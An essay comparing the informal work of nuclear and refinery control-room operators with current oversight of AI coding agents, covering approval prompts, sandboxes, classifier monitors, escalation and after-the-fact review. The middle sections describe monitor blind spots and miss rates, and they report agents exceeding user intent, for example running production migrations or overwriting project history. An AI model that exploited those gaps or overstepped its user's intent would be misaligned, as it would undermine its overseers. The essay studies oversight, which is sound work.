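# What control-room operators do informally, and whether AI oversight replaces it

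## Control-room operators and the work no procedure assigns them

Nuclear power stations, oil refineries and chemical plants run mostly by automatic control, while a small crew of operators watches over them from a control room. Written procedures cover much of what operators do, down to the single valve, but researchers who have spent shifts beside them find that they also do a good deal that nobody wrote down. They change alarm limits so that the important alarms stand out, phone a technician to ask whether a reading is real, or lower a pressure by two bar so that a blocked cooling circuit will start again. An informal function is something operators regularly do for the plant although no procedure, job description or design document assigns it to them.

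People who oversee AI agents are in a position comparable to that of control-room operators, because they are responsible for a process that mostly runs by itself. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans its own steps and carries them out with software tools. Its overseer is responsible for noticing and correcting what it does wrong. It is hard to say whether anybody does the informal part of the operator's job for AI agents without first knowing what the job consists of in a plant.

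### Running an automated plant

Operators control flows of material and energy from a distance. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, gives the example of a blast furnace. Sensors measure its temperature, and an automatic controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and feeds in more or less energy until the two agree. This inner loop runs without a person. The operator works the outer loop, choosing the set point, watching the result and adjusting. A large plant has hundreds of such variables, many of them coupled, so a change in one affects several others. A control action may take minutes to show any effect, and starting up a power station or a petrochemical plant can take days.

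When a value leaves its permitted range, an alarm lights up on a panel or screen and a buzzer sounds. Alarms only inform the operators, whereas an interlock automatically blocks or stops equipment when a measured value crosses a set limit, whether or not they agree. *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies* (Carvalho, Santos and Vidal, 2008) describes an interlock at a Brazilian nuclear plant that shuts off a cooling circuit once the pressure passes 34 bar. A trip is a more drastic automatic response that shuts down the reactor itself. Because the parts of a plant depend on one another, a single failure can set off many alarms. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant may change the state of 500 alarm indicators in the first minute and of more than 800 within two.

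Almost all of this reaches the operator through instruments, and some control systems have a thousand detailed displays. How much operators can see directly depends on the industry. A steelworks control room may have a window onto the molten metal, a refinery offers less to see, and a nuclear process is the least visible of the three. Field operators, who work out among the equipment, partly make up for this. In Kluge's list of refinery roles, they serve as human sensors. They check that the instruments are correct, take samples, warm up equipment and are the first to reach a disturbance. A typical refinery shift has two to five field operators, one console operator and a shift leader.

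The Brazilian plant is a 1,350-megawatt pressurised water reactor. Pressurised water in the primary circuit carries heat from the reactor to steam generators, and the steam drives a turbine in the secondary circuit. The control-room crew has five members. The shift supervisor is responsible for safe and efficient operation and authorises work. Under the supervisor, the foreman oversees the operators. The reactor operator runs the reactor and its safeguards, the secondary-circuit operator runs the steam side and responds to requests from the grid's dispatchers, and the panel operator monitors the auxiliary equipment panels. All but the panel operator hold licences.

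The operators' procedures are on paper and in English, which is not their first language. Each starts with a flowchart, which leads to further flowcharts and finally to checklists. In routine work, the foreman reads an instruction aloud; the operator concerned confirms it, looks at the controls, acts if necessary and reports back. Operators follow written procedures in emergencies too. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), who studied simulated emergencies for the US nuclear regulator, describe these procedures as "highly prescriptive".

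### Supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan calls this arrangement supervisory control, by analogy with an office where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then report back in summary. In an automated plant, a computer takes the place of the staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), which grew out of a US National Research Council workshop, divides the human's part into five steps.

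Planning means deciding what the automation should do and when to shut it down. Instructing, or teaching, means entering that plan into the computer. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation to check whether it is satisfactory and making small corrections to set points. Intervening means interrupting the automatic loop to switch tasks, deal with an emergency or allow maintenance. Learning means using the experience to plan better. During a reactor start-up, for instance, the crew plans the rise in power, sets the controls for the next level, watches the readings, halts the rise if one of them starts to swing, and remembers the episode at the next start-up. These steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting follow each other within moments, an intervention leads to new instructions somewhat later, and what operators learn may change their plans only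 after a long time.

The scheme names the supervisor's duties without explaining how a person carries them out. Someone who monitors has to know what "satisfactory" looks like today, with one pump out for repair and a test under way. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that, for most complex processes, people were thought far better than any computer-based optimal controller in nonroutine circumstances, partly because nobody could quantify the criteria and equations for such circumstances. That judgement concerned the controllers of 1984, but the reason behind it probably applies to procedures as well, since what nobody can specify for a computer is also hard to write into an instruction. Bainbridge (1983) had already argued that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them.

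### Work as written and work as done

Work as written, the task as procedures describe it, can differ from work as done, the task as people carry it out. On paper, the foreman at the Brazilian plant stands at a reading desk and reads out the procedure. But Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, tracked one foreman through the start of a shutdown and found that he went over to the two operators' workstations nearly 40 times in two hours.

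French-speaking ergonomists have drawn this distinction since the 1950s. In 1955 the neuropsychologist André Ombredane and the statistician Jean-Marie Faverge published *L'analyse du travail*, after finding that the aptitude tests of the day did not match the demands of real jobs. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011) lists reasons why the realised task differs from the prescribed one. Operators differ from one another and from one day to the next, conditions fluctuate, and chance events require responses that the prescription does not cover. Planners also do not always know the conditions in which people will perform the task.

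Faverge later distinguished four ways of analysing what a worker does: by gestures and postures, by the information the worker picks up, by the worker's reasoning, and by regulation, meaning the adjustments people make as their surroundings or their own condition change. Regulation matters most for control rooms. In an early study of it, air traffic controllers changed their strategies as traffic grew, apparently to keep their workload bearable while still meeting the demands of the job. Another study compared engineers with operators in starting up a thermoelectric plant. The operators sometimes misunderstood how the process variables were related, but they performed about as well as the engineers, took more variables into account and checked them more often.

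Jens Rasmussen, of the Risø laboratory in Denmark, distinguished three kinds of action. Skill-based action is habit and reflex. Rule-based action applies a known procedure. Knowledge-based action is needed when no rule fits and the person has to reason from an understanding of the system. Carvalho and his co-authors sort their operators' strategies in much the same terms.

Safety engineers long drew a different lesson from the gap. Carvalho and colleagues write that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, reviews of nuclear accidents found human error to be a major component in all of them. In their account, the industry came to treat variation in what people do as something to contain with strict procedures and a rigid division of labour. Work analysis entered safety research largely as a challenge to that view. Erik Hollnagel writes in the aviation-safety magazine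 HindSight (2017) that the terms "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done" were important in the first discussions of resilience engineering, which studies how people keep a system working under changing conditions. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams value the two terms because they make it possible to examine the difference without insisting that either side is right.

That neutrality is worth keeping. *For a Psychosocial Approach to Decent Work* holds that what people do always differs from the task they were set. If so, a gap in a control room is to be expected, and finding one doesn't show that it helps. Crews depart from the written procedure both when they skip a check to finish early and when they skip it because they ran the same test yesterday. What counts as informal also depends on what a plant writes down. Verifying an instrument is an informal function in a plant that leaves it to habit,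 but an ordinary duty in the refineries that Kluge describes.

Some unassigned work does not help the plant. Between nine and eleven on the evening of the shutdown, the reactor operator answered 30 telephone calls. About half the callers asked about the plant's status, and another 40% had business unrelated to operation, such as looking for a colleague or asking for copies. Nobody had assigned him to handle these calls, and the shutdown would probably have gone better if he had not been answering them.

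### The Canadian and Brazilian field studies

Few researchers have published field studies of operating nuclear plants, probably, as Carvalho and colleagues remark, because of the plants' complexity and concerns about safety and security. In Canada, Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns observed and interviewed 27 operators at two plants for more than 200 hours for *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997). One plant had an older control room with almost nothing but hard-wired analogue instruments, and the other had slightly more computer technology. According to Roth, in *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, the team wanted to identify established ways of monitoring and uncover techniques that no document described. They chose normal operation because people commonly assumed that monitoring it was a matter of staying alert for a rare signal. They came to think that monitoring was closer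 to problem-solving, against what *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000) calls a noisy background.

A practice that depends on old panels might disappear along with them. In the follow-up study, researchers watched 11 operators for about 88 hours at a modern plant with more automation and more computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that these operators also had their own strategies, in this case for keeping their workload manageable. Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) gave the journal account in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*. Both studies averaged seven or eight hours of observation per operator, roughly one shift, which is enough to see habits but usually too little to see an emergency.

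The Brazilian group observed for fewer hours but in more detail. Carvalho and colleagues followed five crews for 40 hours: 12 during a reactor shutdown, 6 during tests before start-up, 6 during start-up itself and 16 in a training simulator, where the crews faced accident scenarios. In the plant they used three fixed cameras, a small recorder in each licensed operator's pocket, and four analysts, each following one of those operators. After each observation period they asked the shift supervisor about the crew's cues, its goals and the alternatives it had considered. They then used the notes and recordings to identify micro-incidents, which they define as events that disrupt normal operation and cause a divergence from the prescribed way of working. For each one they coded who saw the problem, who took part, what the goal was, what other options existed and how long the decision took, and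 they published a list of ten.

Recordings like these are good evidence of what people do and fair evidence of why. Talk between colleagues at the moment of decision avoids the faults that the ILO Encyclopaedia associates with evidence gathered later or on request: unreliable memory, interference from the observer, and reasons tidied up after the fact. It can also show that a practice is regular, as when one operator recalls what the crew did about the same blocked circuit last time. The evidence for the operators' reasons is weaker because the researchers often had to infer them, and because operators did some of the thinking aloud at the analysts' request while they worked.

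Neither group's design could show how often informal work prevents an accident. Carvalho and colleagues note that research of this kind rarely sets out to test hypotheses statistically. Their definition of a micro-incident includes a departure from the prescribed way of working, so their list cannot show what share of disturbances crews handle by following procedure. They chose shutdown and start-up because workload is highest then, and in the plant they list the micro-incidents of only one crew for each phase, so a crew's habits cannot be separated from the demands of the phase. A bias toward undercounting informal work is also likely, because operators who expect blame for a violation do not discuss their shortcuts formally, and some may not have shown them to four analysts and three cameras.

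The Brazilian researchers nonetheless conclude that operators' flexibility enables safe and efficient operation. Their evidence shows only that most of the improvisations they recorded on a handful of shifts worked, and that in at least one case the supervisor later regretted his decision. Testing the broader conclusion would require comparing crews that improvise with crews that do not, when both face the same faults. Sheridan and Hennessy noted in 1984 that experimental control is impracticable in a real plant, that a simulator lets researchers force malfunctions but is expensive, and that a simple laboratory task may leave out the conditions that matter. Findings from nuclear plants also may not fully carry over to chemical plants. The kinds of informal work are probably similar, but the amounts may well differ, since a refinery process is easier to see.

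### Six informal functions

Operators notice problems before any alarm sounds, sometimes from cues nobody told them to look for. They quiet alarms that call for no action and make the important alarms and displays easier to see. They settle exceptions, which are situations where the procedures give no answer, a wrong answer or conflicting answers. When a rule or safeguard doesn't fit the state of the plant, they work around it to achieve its purpose. They watch one another's work and, at shift change, tell the next crew what the written record leaves out. Running the process every day keeps them able to judge it, including when the automation fails. The question is whether any current way of overseeing AI agents does each of these things.

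## How AI agents are overseen

Whether an overseer can do any of these six things for an AI agent depends on what information they get, how early they get it, and what they can still do about it. Designs in use in 2026 differ on all three points. Some agents wait for permission before each step. Others work overnight while a second AI model checks their actions, and a person looks at the result in the morning.

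### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that people who write about AI use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs and aim to prevent a failure. Examples include a setting that stops a program from writing outside one folder and a person whose permission the program needs at each step. Oversight either comes after the fact or belongs to management and policy. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Testing a system for dangerous behaviour before release counts as oversight because the test doesn't prevent anything unless somebody acts on the result. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore also needs some control.

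Whether a task counts as oversight or control depends on what one counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated factory line with an inspector at the end who rejects bad products. If the system is only the line, the inspector oversees it, but if the system includes the inspector, the same work is part of its control.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more widely, as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, including stepping in while the system runs. This definition fits the overseer of an agent better, since the same developer may set limits before the agent starts, stop it halfway and read its work afterwards. But the word "deliberate" fits poorly with what researchers found in control rooms, where operators take on informal functions unasked. Gaube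 and colleagues use the word to mean that oversight does not arise incidentally, and that an organisation has to name people for the role and train them. A company could fill every oversight post that the definition calls for and still have nobody performing the informal functions, although a named overseer may also take them on unasked.

### Monitoring, deciding and intervening

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop. The overseer monitors the AI system's work, assesses the risk and decides whether to intervene, for example by correcting an output or halting the system. An intervention changes what the system does next, and the overseer resumes monitoring. This is close to Sheridan's monitoring and intervening, but adds an explicit judgement of risk between them.

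AI oversight happens at three levels. In real time, for example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. At the systemic level, a developer watches results over days or weeks and retrains the system if its accuracy drifts. At the compliance level, an officer enforces legal and contractual obligations. An overseer who cannot handle a risk can pass it to another level. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires someone with the authority, skill and willingness to act while action is still feasible.

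Suppose a developer at a furniture retailer asks an agent to move the customer and order records from an ageing database to PostgreSQL. The agent has to write scripts that convert and copy the old tables, try the scripts on a test copy, run them on the production (live) database, switch the website over and finally delete the old tables. Staff leave the delivery date blank when a customer will collect the goods, but the new table requires a date in every row, so the agent's script fills each blank with the date of the migration. No row goes missing and nothing crashes, but the warehouse will send out furniture that customers meant to pick up. To catch this, the developer would need to see the blanks or the line of code that fills them, notice it among everything else, and know what a blank means at this company.

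The example is invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists real incidents that include an agent's attempts to run migrations against a production database.

### Approval prompts and permission settings

An approval prompt shows a person an agent's next action, which the person allows or refuses before the agent takes it. Settings determine which actions trigger a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, its coding agent Claude Code, in Manual mode, requires approval for most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A looser mode lets the agent edit files in its working folder without approval, and another skips nearly all prompts. Users can also write rules to always allow, always deny or always require approval for particular actions. The program, not the model, enforces these rules.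 Anthropic explains that written instructions affect what the agent tries to do but don't change what the program permits.

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and proposes changes but normally cannot make them until the user approves. The user then sees the whole job at once. They can approve the plan and let the agent run, approve it but check each edit, or send it back with comments. They can also edit the plan themselves in a text editor.

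Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, a set of limits enforced by the operating system. Under the usual settings described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can read files, edit them and run commands inside its project folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to use the network, which is otherwise blocked. It always needs approval to call an outside app or tool labelled "destructive".

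In Manual mode, the retailer's developer would get many prompts, including one for the edit that contains the faulty line and a later one for the command that runs the script on the live database. The later prompt is the alarming one, but by then the developer has already approved the file containing the mistake. In Codex, the edit would trigger no prompt because it stays inside the project folder. A plan would probably show the order of the tables, the backup and the date of the switch, but might not mention blank dates.

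These designs set no deadline, and the agent waits for an answer, so any hurry comes from the number of prompts and the developer's other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, which the company takes as a sign of approval fatigue, where people click through without reading. But most of the commands are presumably harmless, so even careful users would approve a large share of them. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because they can judge a plan and so engage with it more, or perhaps because plans give them more to disagree with. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

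### Escalation by the agent

Escalation means passing a case to a person because the agent judges that it needs one or a rule requires it. In the simplest case, the agent asks a question. How readily it asks is partly a product decision. In Claude Code's auto mode, where software approves the agent's actions, Anthropic nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though it still asks when the user's instructions depend on its asking.

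Repeated refusals can also trigger an escalation. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user if the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, an agent whose request is refused must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The overseer can look through the recent refusals and approve one for a single retry, but the reviewing software may refuse that too. Again, the agent waits as long as the person takes, if someone is available. When Claude Code runs unattended and cannot prompt anyone, it skips the blocked action and continues.

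Filling in a blank date breaks no rule and produces no refusals, so the counters would stay at zero throughout the retailer's migration. A person would learn of this case only if the agent asked about it. The developer could then call the warehouse and find out within minutes what a blank means. But the agent would first have to recognize that the blank might mean something, and in a script it looks like a formatting problem.

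### Automated monitors

An automated monitor is software, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. Anthropic calls the one in Claude Code a classifier, and in recent versions it is on by default in interactive sessions. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder. Nearly all other actions go to the classifier before they run. When the classifier blocks an action, the user gets a notification, and the agent receives the reason and usually tries something else. The user gets no separate warning about actions the classifier allows.

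When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls (its commands to other software), except those that only look something up. Anthropic leaves out what the tools returned and what the agent wrote about its own work, so that hostile text in a web page cannot steer the classifier and the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. As a result, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job before deleting it or made the name up. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, itself an agent, does receive tool outputs and the messages that the main agent shows to the user, though not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It reviews only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, and weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI reports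 that the reviewer approves around 99% of these actions, and that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval.

Claude Code's classifier blocks production migrations by default. The retailer's developer can clear the block by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. A request to run the order migration on the live database tonight would probably be enough. The developer can also tell the agent to wait for a review before it deploys anything, and the classifier will then block deployment until the developer lifts the condition. That limit can be lost in a long session if the program drops the message when it condenses the conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. These controls govern whether the script may run, but the classifier doesn't check the edit that contains the faulty line, because that edit is in the working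 folder.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It let 17% of them through, a rough figure given so few cases. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change is not consent to overwrite the project's history. This explanation is plausible and would apply to the retailer, since "move the orders to PostgreSQL" might look like consent to delete the old tables.

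A more recent comparison strongly favours the software. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may well have read less carefully than the retailer's developer would. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that were about as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, and a model graded the sessions, so some of the gap may reflect who uses which mode and for what. Even so, there is fairly good evidence that such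 a monitor stops more recognisably dangerous commands than a typical user does. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A monitor can read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary, since a model's reasoning may reveal its intent when its actions look harmless, and a rule may still block an action when the model conceals its intent. In the retailer's case, the reasoning might mention filling in the missing dates, but a monitor that looks for bad intent would have no reason to flag that.

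### Review afterwards

After the agent has finished, an overseer can read its trace (the record of its steps, tool calls and written reasoning) or examine what it produced. They usually do this when the task ends, but a complaint or an odd figure in a report can also prompt a review. For code, the overseer typically looks at test results and a diff, which shows the changed lines. They can send the work back, correct it by hand or undo it. Codex keeps transcripts of its automatic reviews on the user's computer, and OpenAI suggests having Codex analyse them before changing the permission settings.

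According to Manheim and Homewood, this kind of oversight can repair a failure only if the reviewer can recognise it and somebody can reverse it or at least limit the damage. Banks sometimes catch a fraud after the payment has gone through but in time to reverse it. The retailer can return to the old database while it exists, but each new order goes only into PostgreSQL and makes the return harder. The deadline for the furniture is shorter because the first lorries leave the next morning.

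In this case the overseer can see the faulty line and has as much time as they want to study it. But Manheim and Homewood warn that even people actively developing a system very often do not understand what a change to its code will affect. Their warning is about real-time oversight, but it probably also applies to much of the review done afterwards. A test that compares the number of rows in the old and new tables would pass despite the faulty line.

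### Legal duties

In the European Union, the law also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems (AI Act, Article 14). Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, read Article 14(4)(a) as requiring that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations and detect anomalies.

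This kind of duty applies to the system rather than to any particular moment in its work, so it does not by itself settle what the overseer sees on screen or how long they have. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act presents oversight as effective without giving evidence or clearly defining what oversight requires. They say this leaves standards bodies such as ISO to work out what meaningful oversight is. They share an earlier critic's worry that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell".

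They want developers and the companies that use AI to argue in writing that their supervision is sufficient for the risk, and to state how each method can fail. Where nothing better exists, they suggest a rough measure that multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the retailer's checks cover 90% of the harmful things an agent might do, detect 80% of those, and leave time to repair half of what they detect. The result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, which shows how much less good detection achieves when there is little time to repair the damage. If Article 14 applied to the retailer's agent, an overseer who could recognise anomalies in database software might satisfy such a requirement without knowing about the blank dates.

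### What developers do

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The study found four forms of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts. In a priori control, developers set permissions, list things the agent must never delete and maintain a file of standing instructions. In co-planning, they draft a plan with the agent, break the job into small pieces and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves. The other two forms are real-time monitoring and post hoc review. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so these categories partly reflect their questions. But the finding that much of the oversight happens before the run seems solid, and a good part of that early work is control by Manheim and Homewood's definitions.

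The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. When developers sensed trouble while an agent was running, they often did so from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. Correcting an agent halfway was also unreliable, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

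Most of the oversight the developers described was review after the agent had finished, and they used four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, explanations and lists of changes for anything odd, and they trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before. The researchers defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. However, one developer read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. None of the shortcuts would catch the retailer's blank dates, since the plan does not mention them, the row counts match and the summary reads well. A developer who knew little about the warehouse would have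 no reason to doubt the agent.

Interviews record what people remember doing, but for *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers use agents for about 40 minutes each. The developers worked on their own projects, such as moving a blog's data to PostgreSQL. The researchers then asked them to diagram how they worked, and used the sessions and diagrams to revise Sheridan's five steps into seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

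Several of the changes follow from agents accepting ordinary language. A written plan already serves as the instruction, so what Sheridan called teaching becomes part of planning. It is a separate step only when the developer tells the agent what to correct instead of making the correction by hand. Judging the finished work, which Sheridan counted as monitoring, became its own stage, as did waiting while the agent ran. Some developers used that time to start other agents, and one watched YouTube. Control-room operators also have quiet hours, but they spend them in front of the panels.

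Sheridan's last step, learning, changed the most. Park and colleagues' developers put lessons into a file that the agent reads before its next task, rather than only remembering them for the next plan. In the online discussions the team later analysed, one developer kept a list of every mistake the agent had made. After the lorries had gone out, the retailer's developer could add a line on what a blank delivery date means, and every later agent would have it. This would not necessarily improve the developer's own understanding of the order system. The researchers showed participants Sheridan's scheme before they drew their diagrams, which may have biased the results towards it. Forty minutes is also too short to show how anyone supervises a job that lasts for days.

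In February 2026, Anthropic published a study based on millions of interactions. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki, that share passes 40% among people with 750 sessions or more, and the rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch says users interrupt when something seems unusual, which would make experienced users a little like control-room operators. But interruptions may also rise because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step. The median stretch of work lasted 45 seconds, which leaves little to watch in most cases, but the longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These findings predate August 2026, when Anthropic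 began to make auto mode the default and the classifier took over most of the approving.

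## Noticing trouble before an alarm sounds

Operators sometimes realise that something is wrong when no alarm has sounded. Tacit noticing means detecting a problem from cues that a person was never told to look for and may be unable to list. The term draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick a familiar face out of thousands but usually cannot explain how. Polanyi granted that a witness could convey some of this knowledge by choosing from a police collection of noses and mouths, but the witness knew the face before seeing the collection. Similarly, an operator may be able to name a cue when a colleague asks afterwards, even though it was never on a list.

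Vigilance differs from noticing trouble early because it means waiting for a known signal. A guard watching a screen for intruders may miss one, but knows what an intruder looks like. An operator responding to an alarm relies on an engineer's earlier decision about which value matters and where its limit lies. Statistical anomaly detection is more flexible, because the software learns the normal range of a measurement, or the normal relation between several, and flags departures from it. But somebody still has to choose the measurements, whereas an operator can also act on things nobody chose to measure, such as a smell or a colleague's tone of voice.

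### Two incidents at the Brazilian plant

During a start-up, with the reactor at about 33% power, a field operator walking through the Brazilian plant saw a leak in an auxiliary tank. If the level fell far enough, the reactor could trip. The tank had no alarm window in the control room, and its level appeared only on a strip-chart recorder on an auxiliary panel, far from the main desk. The field operator phoned the secondary-circuit operator, who asked how serious the leak was and then called the supervisor. He told the supervisor that the water was going down, that nobody knew where it was going, and that they might have a trip. The supervisor asked whether they could fill the tank while they looked for the leak. The operator said not yet and told someone to go and read the chart. The transcript that Carvalho and colleagues published ends with the operator asking whether the level is falling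 too fast.

Here a person clearly noticed trouble before any alarm, but doing so probably didn't require tacit knowledge. Anyone who saw the leak would have understood it, and looking for leaks is presumably part of a field operator's job. Somebody had to be in the right place, and an alarm on the tank would have detected the leak just as well, perhaps sooner. The field operator also needed a way to report what he saw. The plant did not allow radios or pagers, which might have interfered with the instruments, so people working outside the control room had to find a phone. In some places they could not hear the loudspeakers when the control room called them.

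The same crew had a stranger problem at 12.5% power, while the reactor operator was raising the power. A value in the limitation system, which automatically keeps the reactor within set limits, should have moved from 12.5 to 17.5. Instead it stuck, then jumped to 28 and oscillated. As he told the supervisor, you could have seen it stick only if you happened to be passing. He stopped the power increase at once and phoned an instrumentation technician.

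The technician recognised the pattern. The value is made up of several signals, including the flow of feedwater to the steam generators, and when that flow is very low, small variations in it can produce false readings. The crew needed to increase the flow, which required more power, but they had stopped raising power because of the oscillation. The technician suggested going up by 5% to see whether the flow would leave the low zone. The supervisor agreed, and it worked. Carvalho and colleagues point out that no procedure covers raising the power of such a reactor by 5% just to see whether an oscillation stops, and they class the decision as a violation.

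This case fits the definition better, because the number 12.5 is not alarming in itself. It was wrong only because the power was rising and the operator expected the value to follow. Software could have flagged the difference if an engineer had thought to have it compare the two. The good outcome is weaker evidence for the decision to raise power, because if the technician had been mistaken, the crew would have raised the power of a reactor with a real fault in one of its protective systems.

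Cues that nobody listed can also mislead operators. During the shutdown that Carvalho and colleagues observed, the panel operator had heard about a scaffold beside one of the plant's two boilers and doubted that the boiler was ready. The previous shift had prepared it, the paperwork was complete, and the boiler was available throughout. He tried to start the other boiler instead, which the shift had not tested, and it failed.

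### How people detect a problem

Laboratory studies of problem solving usually give people the problem, so they show little about how people find one. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) studied how people first become concerned that events may be taking an unexpected and undesirable direction. They reviewed a collection of more than 1,000 incidents from interviews with nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers, fire commanders and others, and added eight interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons. A conference version (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 1999) drew on 52 incidents selected from earlier work.

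In one account, an experienced nurse training a newcomer in a neonatal unit walked past an incubator and stopped. The baby's colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly looked slightly rounded. The chart showed an unstable temperature, and a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. She fetched the doctor, who started antibiotics right away. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trainee had also seen the temperature fall over four readings and had turned up the heat in the incubator.

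According to an older theory by Cowan, people recognise a problem when small discrepancies between the actual and the desired state accumulate past a threshold. Klein and colleagues object that this takes for granted the hardest part, which is recognising a sign as a discrepancy. Both nurses could see the same baby, but to the trainee a falling temperature meant that the baby was cold. A sign becomes a discrepancy only for someone who expects something else, and the trainee didn't know how sepsis begins. In subtle cases, the researchers argue, seeing the cue and reinterpreting the situation may be the same act.

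Expectations also let people notice when something fails to happen. In the 1991 Gulf War, a US Navy commander received a report that Iraq had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction. No nearby ships were sending messages about it, so he concluded, correctly, that the report was probably wrong. A similar absence could expose the furniture retailer's faulty migration, because a warehouse manager who glanced at the new order table might wonder why no customer was coming to collect anything.

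Some experienced people set a deadline when they feel vaguely uneasy. One firefighter sets an imaginary egg timer when things go more slowly than expected, and withdraws if conditions keep getting worse. A surgeon removing a gallbladder through small incisions will switch to open surgery if the team cannot identify the right duct within another five minutes. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who relied on the same kind of cue, growing suspicious when an agent ran for unusually long.

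But experience also gives people more ways to explain a warning away. Klein and colleagues cite research on nuclear plants and steel mills in which operators stuck to an early diagnosis despite the evidence, while people who arrived later often saw the problem. Distrusting the evidence is sometimes right, however. One nurse suspected low blood sugar in a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaky. A quick test put the level between 45 and 90, and only a level below 45 counted as critical. She repeated the test several times, blaming the test strips or her own technique, and finally asked someone from the laboratory to draw blood. The result was 25. If it had been 70, her persistence would look like the operators' stubbornness, so the useful thing she did was probably to seek an independent measurement.

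These accounts are weaker evidence than the Brazilian recordings. People told them from memory, and Klein and colleagues treat them as a source of hypotheses. The team looked for difficult incidents and did not count how often experienced people worry about nothing. A nurse who briefly worried about a healthy baby is unlikely to appear in the collection.

### Relevant signs against a noisy background

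A typical nuclear control room has about 3,000 indicators and controls, according to Boring, Mortenson and colleagues (2022) in *Humans with/as Big Data in Nuclear Energy*. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, a Canadian study, concludes that the hard part of monitoring is identifying and pursuing the relevant findings against a noisy background, rather than spotting one faint irregularity among thousands of steady readings. The study found strong consistencies between two plants with different control rooms, so the noise was probably not peculiar to one set of panels.

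Much of the noise arises because something in the plant is always out of order. Klein and colleagues, drawing on the Canadian study, explain that equipment failures kept accumulating. These did not endanger the plant, but many could not be repaired until a shutdown. Operators therefore had to keep track of current defects, repairs under way and malfunctioning sensors. Much of an operator's skill is knowing which abnormal readings do not matter that day. An unexpectedly low flow, for example, might mean that a pump was failing, that a sensor had failed, or that the maintenance crew had taken the pump out of service that morning.

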